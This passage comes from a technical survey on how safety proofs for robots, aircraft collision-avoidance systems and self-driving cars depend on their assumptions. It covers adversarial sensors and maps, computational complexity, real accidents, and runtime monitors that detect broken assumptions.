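If the robot sees an obstacle that isn't on the map, it starts an evasive manoeuvre. Let R(τ) be all the space that such manoeuvres could pass through if they began at time τ, and let F(t) be the robot's field of view at time t. Ivanov and Campbell require that

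R(τ) ⊆ union of F(t) over all t from 0 to τ

The robot must therefore already have observed all the space it might need to escape. For a robot that travels in a straight line and can only brake, R(τ) is its stopping distance. If it can see 8 metres ahead and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it may travel at up to 4 metres per second. At 6 metres per second it would need 18 metres to stop, 10 of them unseen. At corners, the robot has to swing wide to see round them in time, even though the fastest route stays close to the wall.

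Ivanov and Campbell prove that a robot that follows this rule, and plans its escape space clear of known obstacles, won't hit the first unknown obstacle it sees. They also argue, without a formal proof, that the rule is necessary, because the attacker could have removed an obstacle from any part of the map the robot hasn't checked. That argument assumes the evasive manoeuvre for each obstacle is fixed in advance. A robot that can choose among several manoeuvres may need to have observed the space for only one of them.

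If the attacker adds false obstacles to the map, the robot takes unnecessary detours but doesn't crash. Ivanov and Campbell assume that some route remains open on the false map. Without that assumption, an attacker could draw a wall across every route and stop the robot, much as a false sensor reading can.

The obstacles must also be stationary. If they can move, one may enter the escape space after the robot has checked it, so the designer again needs a speed limit.

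### Reports that an adversary can alter

In the sensor attacks above, the adversary could change a limited number of readings by any amount. Other researchers let it alter every observation, but only slightly. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) studies an adversary that sees the true state s at every step and picks the agent's observation from an allowed set B(s).

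Two states can look the same to the robot whenever the adversary can produce the same observation in both. For example, if the adversary can shift the obstacle's reported cell by one, it can report an obstacle in cell 2 as being in cell 1. If the obstacle stays in cell 2, the adversary can repeat this report forever, so the robot can never rule out cell 2 and may never cross.

Remembering earlier observations can still help in other models. If one state always leads to another, an agent that recognises the first knows what comes next, even if the next observation is false. Kaplowitz and colleagues expect an adversary to respond by also misreporting states where a mistake would do the agent little harm, so that the agent can't use them to predict what follows.

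In some of these models, no policy is best for every starting state. Researchers first proved this for agents without memory, and a later proof covers agents that remember their whole history. In the two-button example, the best choice depends on which world the agent is in, and an adversary can make the worlds look the same. A best policy does exist once the designer specifies how likely each starting state is.

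These results are about expected reward, so they don't prove that anything is safe. Without probabilities for the starting states, a designer can still look for the policy with the best worst case over all of them.

### Guarantees that are hard to compute

In the cases so far, removing an assumption has meant that no policy could provide both safety and progress. In other cases a suitable policy may exist, but finding it takes too long to compute, or no algorithm can always determine whether one exists.

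Latha and colleagues classify these problems for robust POMDPs, in which the probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. Part of their classification appears below. A *limit-sure* guarantee means that for every probability below 1, some policy succeeds with at least that probability.

| Guarantee | Avoid bad states, full observation | Avoid bad states, partial observation | Reach a goal, partial observation |
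|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Limit-sure | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| At least probability p | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

In the last two columns, the agent sees part of the state and the environment sees all of it. If the environment also sees only part of the state, the entries stay the same except for almost-sure reaching, where the answer is unknown.

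An algorithm runs in *linear time* if doubling the size of the model roughly doubles the running time. An *EXPTIME-complete* problem can be solved in time exponential in the size of the model, and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved in exponential time. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case of an EXPTIME-complete problem quickly, whether or not it uses belief supports.

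For a problem in *NP ∩ coNP*, the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case for the problems of this kind discussed here. For an *undecidable* problem, no algorithm can give the correct answer for every model, even with unlimited time and memory.

The undecidability already arises in ordinary POMDPs, which have no adversary and exactly known probabilities. Measuring every probability exactly would therefore not help in general, but making the whole state visible would.

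### Turning uncertain probabilities into an opponent

Latha and colleagues obtain these results by proving that robust POMDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, which have hidden state, chance and two players. They turn a robust POMDP into a game by making nature the second player, as Bovy and colleagues (2024) had already done for expected rewards.

The uncertainty sets must be *polytopes*, which are shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners. For example, if the obstacle moves right with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise stays still, the set is a line segment with two corners. Nature only needs to choose between the corners, because it can reach any point in between by choosing at random. For instance, picking 0.1 and 0.3 equally often is the same as picking 0.2.

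Latha and colleagues also translate games into robust POMDPs, by turning each of the opponent's moves into a corner of an uncertainty set. This is difficult because the opponent in a game can observe something after the agent acts and before making its own move, while nature in a robust POMDP cannot. They solve this by adding a step in which the agent has only one useful action, so that nature can make the same observation.

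Describing an opponent through ranges of probabilities does not make the problem easier. The translation works in both directions, so any fast general method for these robust POMDPs would also solve the games quickly.

Latha and colleagues assume a finite model whose uncertainty sets are rectangular, so nature can choose separately for each state and action. Nature can also choose again at every step, after seeing the agent's action. The results don't automatically apply if nature must choose once and keep its choice, as with the drone's dented blade. The model must also list every corner of its uncertainty sets. A set described by a few ranges can have very many corners, so "linear time" may still be a long time.

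### What an algorithm can still do

A computer may still be able to solve many cases of an undecidable problem. Changing the question slightly can also make the problem decidable.

One such change is to fix the number of steps. There are then only finitely many possible histories, and it is enough to consider nature's choices at the corners of each polytope. Bovy and colleagues prove that for expected reward over a finite horizon, some policy always achieves the best possible guarantee, even if the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. For discounted reward over an unlimited horizon, they leave open whether the same kind of equilibrium always exists.

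The calculation may still be enormous. With two actions and two possible observations after each action, a deterministic policy for 10 steps specifies an action for each of 1,023 observation sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. An algorithm can discard many of them at once, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the horizon.

A computer can also calculate upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability of surviving forever. If no policy survives 100 steps with probability at least 0.99, none survives forever with that probability. If the computer finds a policy and proves that it survives forever with probability at least 0.995, that policy meets a 0.99 requirement. But for some models, the algorithm may never close the gap between the bounds.

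Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate a bound of this kind for a policy that depends on camera images. One program estimates the state from the image, and another chooses an action from the estimate. Their method works out how large a change to each image the policy can certainly withstand:

1. Choose a maximum size for the change.
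2. Find a set of actions that includes every action an adversary could cause with changes of that size.
3. Simulate each action and repeat from each resulting state until the time limit.
4. If no simulated run reaches an unsafe state, certify the size and try a larger one.

The true tolerance is at least the certified value as long as the assumptions hold. Wu and colleagues assume that the starting state is known and that each action has only one possible result, which a simulator can calculate. The number of runs to simulate grows quickly with the time limit. If the adversary could cause two different actions at each of 20 steps, there would be about a million runs.

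Checking a given controller is also much easier than finding the best one. If the model has 1,000 states and the controller uses 10 memory states to remember its past, there are at most 10,000 combinations. If the designer assumes that the environment can see the current combination, a standard algorithm can calculate the highest probability of failure in polynomial time. An environment that sees less can't make failure more likely, so the result is an upper bound. If the designer instead assumes that the environment also has only partial information, finding its worst behaviour is itself a POMDP problem.

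Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, give both the defender and the adversary a limited number of memory states. Once both controllers are fixed, the system is a finite *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with known probabilities, which a computer can analyse. Ramasubramanian and colleagues search for a defender that works against every adversary with a given amount of memory. They call it reasonable to assume that the defender knows this amount, but an adversary with one more memory state might find an attack that the analysis doesn't cover.

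### Assumptions about the world and assumptions about the calculation

Some of these assumptions are needed to make a guarantee true, and others only to make it computable. An assumption is of the second kind if the designer can satisfy it by changing only the model. For example, a designer can make an uncertainty set rectangular by adding combinations of probabilities that never occur, or model the environment as seeing everything even though real people don't. Such changes make the agent more cautious, but a guarantee that holds in the changed model also holds in the original.

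Changing the model cannot slow a real obstacle or stop an attacker from taking over a fourth sensor out of seven. If these things can happen and the model leaves them out, the guarantee may be false, however much computing power is available.

The two separability assumptions that Carr and colleagues made for the drone and the balloon mainly simplify the calculation. If safety depends on something the drone can't see, their two-stage method no longer applies, but a designer can still compute a shield from belief supports, which takes exponential computation. Assuming a finite model makes the calculation possible, but it also affects whether the guarantee is true. If a warehouse floor is divided into cells, the guarantee holds only if the model includes every move that a real cart can make between them.

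A faster calculation can also require a stronger assumption about the world. Fawzi and colleagues describe a method that looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings, and it recovers the state whenever recovery is possible. Finding that set is NP-hard. Even determining how many attacks a system with p sensors can tolerate can take up to 2ᵖ matrix calculations, or about 34 billion for 35 sensors.

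A faster method minimises the total size of the supposed false signals instead of the number of attacked sensors. It is certain to recover the state despite attacks on q sensors only if, for every possible difference between two states, every set of q sensors registers less of that difference than the remaining sensors do. On a randomly generated system with 20 sensors, it succeeded in every trial with up to five attacked sensors, whereas the theoretical limit is nine. The attacks in these trials were also random, and a deliberate attacker might defeat the method with fewer sensors. A designer who chooses it must therefore be able to justify assuming a smaller maximum number of attacked sensors.

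## How the assumptions fit aircraft, road vehicles and robots

Mathematics can show that a robot needs a limit on an obstacle's speed, but not whether real obstacles keep to that limit. To find out, someone has to examine the system in question. Four questions cover most of what a safety proof needs:

- Can the designer limit what others may do?
- Can the agent trust its sensors?
- Are the other agents obliged to cooperate?
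- Is there a safe state to stop in?

The last question matters because an agent that can always stop safely loses only time when it is too cautious. The robot beside the row of cells could always stop safely, but an aircraft in flight never can.

### Advice to pilots

All large airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The established version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X. Both are meant to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

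*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how ACAS X chooses its advice. The designers write a *Markov decision process*, which is a POMDP without the hidden state. It has up to 10 million states, which describe the aircraft's positions and motion, and it gives probabilities for what the aircraft will do next. A near collision has a large penalty, and each alert has a small one. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and stores the expected penalty for each piece of advice in a table.

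The system accounts for hidden state only during flight. Once per second, it turns noisy sensor readings into a belief about both aircraft and uses this belief to look up the best advice.

ACAS X therefore models both the other aircraft, called the *intruder*, and its own pilot probabilistically. TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If ACAS X made the same assumption about timing, its table would contain no alerts for the last five seconds before a collision, because any response would come too late. It instead assigns probabilities to many possible delays, so a late alert may still be worth giving.

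In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision to 4.8 percent of the risk with no system, while TCAS reduced it to 9.0 percent. ACAS X also gave 40 percent fewer alerts than TCAS. But it gave over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, a situation the designers had not explicitly modelled.

Pilots are harder to model accurately than aircraft. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that advice optimised for a pilot who always responds can become less safe when a real pilot doesn't. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, add that pilots respond more readily in some encounters than in others. A simulation that uses one average response rate for all encounters can underestimate the risk in those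 where pilots are least likely to respond.

An analysis of a large set of recorded advisories put the overall probability that a pilot responds at only 56 percent. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision, so a pilot who can see the other aircraft passing safely may have good reason not to respond. But a proof that assumes pilots follow the advisories doesn't cover these cases.

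### Proofs about the advice

Low average risk is different from a guarantee. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when a given piece of advice is certain to prevent a near collision. They made three main assumptions:

- The intruder keeps flying in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration.
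- The pilot's own vertical acceleration never exceeds a stated limit.

If an aircraft starts level and accelerates upwards at a until it reaches a climb rate v, its height gain t seconds after the pilot responds is

h(t) = ½ a t² while t < v/a

h(t) = v t − v²/(2a) afterwards

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and approaching each other head-on at a combined 1,000 knots. The system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If she responds after five seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, she is 100 feet higher about 10.6 seconds after the advice. The aircraft must still be 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment, so the system must give the advice while they are at least 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) apart. Each additional second of delay adds about 1,700 feet to this distance.

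The calculation fails if the intruder changes course. If the intruder starts the same climb at the same moment, the two aircraft stay at the same height, however well the pilot follows the advice she receives.

The ACAS X table is too complicated to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues compared it with their safe regions. They checked all 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice stored in the table, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

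The strictest test required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. It covered the roughly 196 billion combinations where no advice was yet in force. In about 15 billion of these, the table's choice failed although another choice would have passed. In over 10 billion more, no available advice passed.

Many of these failures were harmless because ACAS X would have corrected its advice in time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore ran a second test that allowed one later correction. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, which included a five-second delay at both extremes. In the lower case, the pilot hardly changed her vertical speed during the delay. In the higher case, she could accelerate at up to 0.5 g and overshoot the advice by more.

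Some of the remaining failures were not real dangers either, because the test was stricter than safety required. But the comparison revealed unexpected behaviour in the version of the table then under development, and the failures gave the developers difficult cases to test. The comparison assumed that the system had exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, and it didn't check the values that ACAS X calculates between the stored points.

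Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated it as an opponent that may accelerate up or down by at most c at any time, and the pilot doesn't know its acceleration. If the advice is to climb, she has to gain height on an intruder that may be climbing too. Her aircraft therefore has to satisfy

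a_max ≥ a_lo + c

where a_max is the greatest acceleration it can manage and a_lo is the acceleration that the advice requires. If a_max is half of gravity and a_lo is a quarter, the intruder's limit c can be at most a quarter. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no proof is possible against an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. That is a reasonable restriction when one airliner meets another, but it could exclude a fighter jet.

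Jeannin and colleagues proved that the pilot can always avoid a near collision if the advice comes from their safe regions and the intruder stays within its limit. For an intruder that turns left or right, they proved this only in the simplest case, where one piece of advice has to be safe forever. None of these results shows that a real pilot will fly the required path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses one of these proofs, still lists the pilot's reaction time among the assumptions.

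### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had TCAS, which told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the passenger jet's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

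TCAS has a safeguard that can ensure two aircraft receive compatible advice. Each device sends the other aircraft an instruction not to climb or not to descend. If both devices choose the same direction at the same moment, the device on the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its advice. The safeguard can't ensure that both crews follow the advice.

In terms of the earlier section on contracts, the cargo crew's safety depended on a clause that the other crew broke. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would have been prevented if TCAS had detected this and changed the cargo crew's instruction to a climb. The TCAS logic at the time did not allow that reversal. Engineers later changed the logic, and the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS when a controller's instructions conflict with it.

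The rule change made cooperation more likely, and the system also relied on it less after the software change. Cleaveland and colleagues' model depends on cooperation even less, because the intruder's permitted moves include moving the wrong way.

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at a height of about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS had warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds earlier. It did not tell them to climb or descend, because its designers disabled those instructions close to the ground, so a proof that the instructions are safe could not have helped the crew.

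### Following another car

A car has more vehicles around it than an aircraft does, and much less room to avoid them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the observation that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and could avoid every such situation only by not driving.

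Researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model with a weaker guarantee. A car that follows its rules should never cause an accident, and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others where it can. The rules are based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents them as assumptions and guarantees, which makes RSS a contract among road users.

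Its simplest rule is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Suppose that car brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind may still be accelerating when this happens, needs some time to respond, and then brakes more gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops. The last one gives the front car's stopping distance.

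Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_r is 4 and b_f is 8. The gap is then

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

The 40.375-metre gap is about two seconds' travel. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, its stopping distance falls from 25 to 20 metres and the safe gap grows to 45.375 metres. A rear car that left only 40.375 metres could hit the front car at about 6 metres per second, or 23 kilometres per hour.

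A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. As long as the gap is safe, no collision can happen. When it stops being safe, the rear car responds as the rule requires, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to check the proof for movement along a lane. RSS has similar rules for sideways movement and junctions. It considers the other cars one at a time, so the amount of computation stays manageable as traffic gets heavier.

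Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that developers would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times safer than a human driver, and then start again whenever they changed the software. A proof of safety would avoid this problem with road testing, which is also discussed in the section on open environments.

But the proof depends on b_f, and the rear car cannot know how well the front car's brakes work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that if the front car brakes harder than b_f, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. A designer could remove this assumption by setting b_f to infinity, which treats the front car as able to stop instantly. The gap in the example would then be 65.375 metres, and traffic could not flow normally.

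That caution would not be purely theoretical. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than any brakes would stop it.

The rear car's own brakes matter even more. If the car can rely on braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap falls from 40 to about 13 metres. A manufacturer can test those brakes, but the tested figure can be wrong on ice.

### What is reasonable to expect

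Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set such numbers, because the numbers determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The engineering organisation IEEE moved towards this in 2022 with IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind safety models for automated driving.

Under the standard, developers should consider *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour by other road users. For a set of common situations, it specifies which aspects of that behaviour a model must bound. When a car follows another, the model must bound how hard the car in front may brake. When a car passes a hidden area, the model must bound how fast someone might come out of it. Other bounds cover speed, acceleration, changes of direction and response time.

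IEEE 2846 does not set numerical limits for its assumptions about other road users. Two manufacturers can follow it and keep different distances because one assumes the car ahead brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared and the other assumes 10. This is sensible for a standard that has to apply on wet and dry roads and in many countries, but it leaves the most contested decision to manufacturers. A lower limit lets the car keep up with traffic, but more accidents fall outside the guarantee.

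The standard makes the limits easier to dispute, because an investigator can compare a stated braking figure with recordings of real drivers, which she could not do with a claim that a car "drives carefully".

### Two failures on American roads

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the human operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators.

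The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was then over 100 metres away from her. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it could have stopped within 60 metres.

But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. When it finally recognised the emergency, it delayed its response for a second. The designers had included this delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in.

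The car's list of moves a pedestrian might make was therefore too short. People cross roads between crosswalks every day, so any reasonable reading of "foreseeable" includes crossing there. The fallback also assumed that the operator would stay attentive, but the Board found that Uber had done too little to keep operators from becoming complacent.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, an event that is much harder to foresee. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

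According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

Under a model like RSS, the human driver would be responsible for the first impact, but the Cruise car caused the dragging. It had lost track of the person it had just hit, and its designers had assumed that the roadside was safer than the middle of the road, which is usually true but not when someone is under the car.

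### Blind corners

A robot that approaches a corner doesn't know whether anyone is behind it. A cautious designer assumes that somebody is always just out of view and walking towards the robot. If the robot travels at speed v, responds after ρ seconds and brakes at b, it stops after ρ + v/b seconds. During that time, a person who walks at speed u keeps coming closer. The distance the robot has to see ahead is

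s = vρ + v²/(2b) + u(ρ + v/b)

A robot that moves at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds before it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, needs 2 metres and 1.5 seconds to stop. A person who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second can cover 2.25 metres in that time, so the robot has to see 4.25 metres ahead. If people may run at 3 metres per second, it has to see 6.5 metres ahead.

Ivanov and Campbell's rule for untrusted maps also requires a robot to see the space it needs for stopping, but it assumes that obstacles are stationary. In this example, the distance needed more than doubles when people are moving.

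The formula can also give a speed limit. If the robot can see only 4.25 metres and people may run, it has to slow to about 1.2 metres per second. If it can see less than 1.5 metres, it must not move at all, because a runner could cover that distance before the robot started to brake.

This rule guarantees only that the robot has stopped before anyone touches it, which roboticists call *passive safety*. A person reading a phone may still walk into the stationary robot, and the robot may be unable to back away because a wall or another person is behind it, so no braking rule can guarantee that there will be no contact.

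A stricter version also leaves the other person enough room to stop. If she needs a second to notice the robot and another half a metre to halt, she travels 2 metres, and the robot has to see 6.25 metres instead of 4.25. This guarantee is stronger, but it depends on a little cooperation, because it assumes that she is paying attention.

The protection that passive safety offers depends on what runs into the robot. A pedestrian who bumps into a small stationary robot will probably be fine, but a cyclist may be hurt. The designer must also decide whether to include cyclists in the model, since a cyclist at 6 metres per second would raise the required viewing distance to 11 metres.

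Cars face the same problem beside parked vehicles. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 to less than 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that the child's injuries were minor.

At 17 miles per hour, a car that responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.4 metres to stop. If a child might step out 3 metres ahead, the car can drive no faster than 4 metres per second, or about 9 miles per hour, to be sure of stopping in time. If the distance is 1 metre, the limit falls below 4 miles per hour. To guarantee stopping for every possible child, a car would have to drive this slowly past every parked vehicle. A car that drives faster relies on an assumption about where children will appear or accepts some risk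 of hitting one.

### Fences and timetables

Some operators change the surroundings to fit the proof's assumptions. Many automated warehouses do not normally allow people on the floor where the robots work, so the planner does not have to predict what a pedestrian will do. The robots' movements are bounded because the same company programs them all, and a central computer can assign each one a path.

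People still have to go in to pick up fallen goods or repair a robot. Amazon gives these workers a vest that its robots can detect from a distance, so the robots can slow down and steer clear. This makes the hidden state observable to the robots, but only if everybody wears the vest. The delivery robot passing a shelf with a worker behind it would be much safer in a building like this.

Railways have worked in a similar way for well over a century. They divide the track into sections called *blocks* and normally allow only one train into a block at a time. Every train's position is then known to within a block, and drivers don't need to see the train ahead. Many lines also have equipment that automatically brakes a train if it passes a red signal, so safety depends less on whether the driver cooperates.

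Engineers design the sensors to fail in a safe direction. In a common design, a train's wheels interrupt an electric current in the rails, which shows that the block is occupied. If the power fails, the current stops too and the signal turns red. A failure of this kind may make trains wait unnecessarily, but it doesn't cause a collision.

A stationary train is safe only if the signals behind it work, so its safe state depends on the sensors. In 1988, a loose wire left after maintenance work kept a signal near Clapham Junction in London from turning red behind a stationary train. Another train ran into the stationary one, and 35 people died.

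Block signals keep trains on the same track apart, but they also don't protect a train from one that leaves the neighbouring track. In January 2026, near Adamuz in southern Spain, part of a high-speed train derailed into the path of a train on the neighbouring line, and more than 40 people died.

Fenced and scheduled systems can still be a good choice despite these accidents, because they rely on few assumptions and staff can inspect a wire, a rail or a gate before anything goes wrong. Road operators can't check in the same way how next week's pedestrians will behave. They can get some of the same benefit by separating cyclists from cars or closing a street near a school, but each measure limits who may use the road.

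The answers to the four questions can differ within a single system, so the table gives the main condition or exception for each. It also covers the software agents from the earlier section.

| System | Can others' moves be bounded? | Can the sensors be trusted? | Are others obliged to cooperate? | Is there a safe state to stop in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, against less manoeuvrable aircraft | Mostly, if the other aircraft has a working transponder | Yes, but crews don't always follow the advice | No, and TCAS gave no climb or descend instruction in the 2025 Washington collision |
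| Cars on public roads | Only by deciding what is reasonable to expect | Not behind obstacles, as in Santa Monica in 2026 | Yes, by law, but people break it | Often, but not always on a motorway or after a collision |
| Robots among pedestrians | Yes, if the limit allows for runners and cyclists | Not round corners | Hardly, and 2025 research on interactive planning shows why their reactions matter | Usually, though people may still walk into the robot |
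| Robots in fenced warehouses | Yes, while people stay out or wear a detectable vest | Mostly, and staff can inspect them | Yes, under the operator's rules | Usually |
| Trains on signalled track | Yes, while trains stay on the track, as one did not at Adamuz in 2026 | Mostly, because many faults turn signals red | Yes, and automatic brakes can enforce it | Usually, if the signals protect the stationary train |
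| Software agents | Not the text they read, but designs such as CaMeL (2025) can limit what it causes | No, if attackers can write what the agent reads | No | Often, if the agent can leave a task unfinished without harm |

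## Detecting a broken assumption and falling back safely

The safety proof for the robots in a fenced warehouse holds only while everyone who enters wears a detectable vest. The proof includes no check for this, so a separate mechanism has to detect when someone enters without a vest and bring the robots to a safe state before they hit anyone. That mechanism can work only if the assumption is stated precisely enough to check.

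### How well researchers state their assumptions

Li and colleagues extracted 423 stated assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on *runtime assurance*, which means checking or correcting a machine while it operates. The team gave each assumption one or more of 14 subject tags, for a total of 637 tags.

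Modelling accounts for 53.8 percent of these tags, including the assumption that a set of equations describes the machine accurately enough. Sensing and perception together account for only 8.5 percent, and the environment and other agents for 7.1 percent. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but assumptions about perception appeared less often with safety guarantees than with performance guarantees. Li and colleagues suggest that many papers assume accurate sensors without saying so.

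The percentages are rough. Li and colleagues tagged the assumptions by hand and double-checked a sample of 10 to 20 percent. One broad tag, for the way a model simplifies the system, accounts for 35.5 percent and may include some statements about sensors that belong elsewhere. They also left out research on security and on interaction with people, where assumptions about adversaries and human behaviour are presumably more common. They counted only what researchers publish, so they may have missed checks that engineers make but papers omit for lack of space.

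A monitor can only check assumptions that someone has identified. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, delays and missing readings, and show how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. An engineer can then compare the limits with measurements from the real system.

### From an assumption to an alarm

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks a condition while the system operates. Consider the assumption, from the rule for following another car, that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. An engineer can turn it into a monitor in three steps:

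1. Express the assumption as a condition on signals that the system observes. For example, radar measures the front car's speed, so the monitor can calculate how quickly that speed falls.
2. Set a threshold that allows for measurement error.
3. Specify what the system does when the signal crosses the threshold, such as braking fully at once.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more breaches. Suppose the measured braking is wrong by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. With a threshold of 8.5, the monitor never raises a false alarm, but it may miss braking as hard as 9. Lowering the threshold to 7.5 ensures that it catches every breach, but it may then raise an alarm when the front car brakes at just over 7, which the assumption allows.

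Most proofs depend on several assumptions, and a monitor often can't establish for certain whether each one holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They then combine these estimates according to the logic of the proof. The monitors need *calibration*, so that when a monitor reports 0.9, its assumption holds 90 percent of the time. Because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one, Ruchkin and colleagues also define a *conservative* monitor, which never overstates its confidence:

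Pr(assumption holds | monitor reports p) ≥ p, for every p

If the proof needs all its assumptions and we treat them as independent, we can multiply our confidence in each one to estimate the probability that they all hold. Ten assumptions with a confidence of 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If no two of them ever fail at the same time, the probability that all ten hold is 0.50.

Independence matters even more for backups. Suppose a proof needs only one of two sensors to work, and each works with probability 0.95. The probability that both fail is 0.0025 if they fail independently, but 0.05, or 20 times as high, if they always fail together.

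Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method on the mountain car, a standard control problem, and on an underwater vehicle, both with neural-network controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. But confidence in the assumptions is a useful warning only if breaking them usually leads to failure. For instance, if a proof assumes noiseless measurements, its monitor will raise an alarm almost constantly on a real machine.

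An assumption about an error rate is harder to monitor, because no single observation can refute it. Suppose a designer assumes that a camera misses at most 2 percent of pedestrians, but it misses 1 percent in dry weather and 20 percent in rain. If 5 percent of pedestrians appear in rain, the overall miss rate is 1.95 percent, so the assumption seems to hold even though the camera is dangerous in rain.

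Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore write a separate contract for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and update it with data from the field. They calculate the remaining uncertainty after n observations in a given situation as

u = W / (n + W)

where W is a starting weight, usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, "detected" and "missed", the uncertainty about rain falls to 0.1 only after 18 observations in rain, however many thousands the camera has made in sunshine. The method assumes that the failure rate stays roughly constant within each situation. It can show that a camera is unsuitable for rainy nights, but it accumulates evidence too slowly to detect a sudden fault just before a collision.

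### Monitoring what a camera sees

Some conditions, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding something, are easy to recognise in an image but hard to express as speeds and distances. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. An engineer supplies reference images of the required condition, and the monitor measures how far the current embedding is from that of the nearest reference image.

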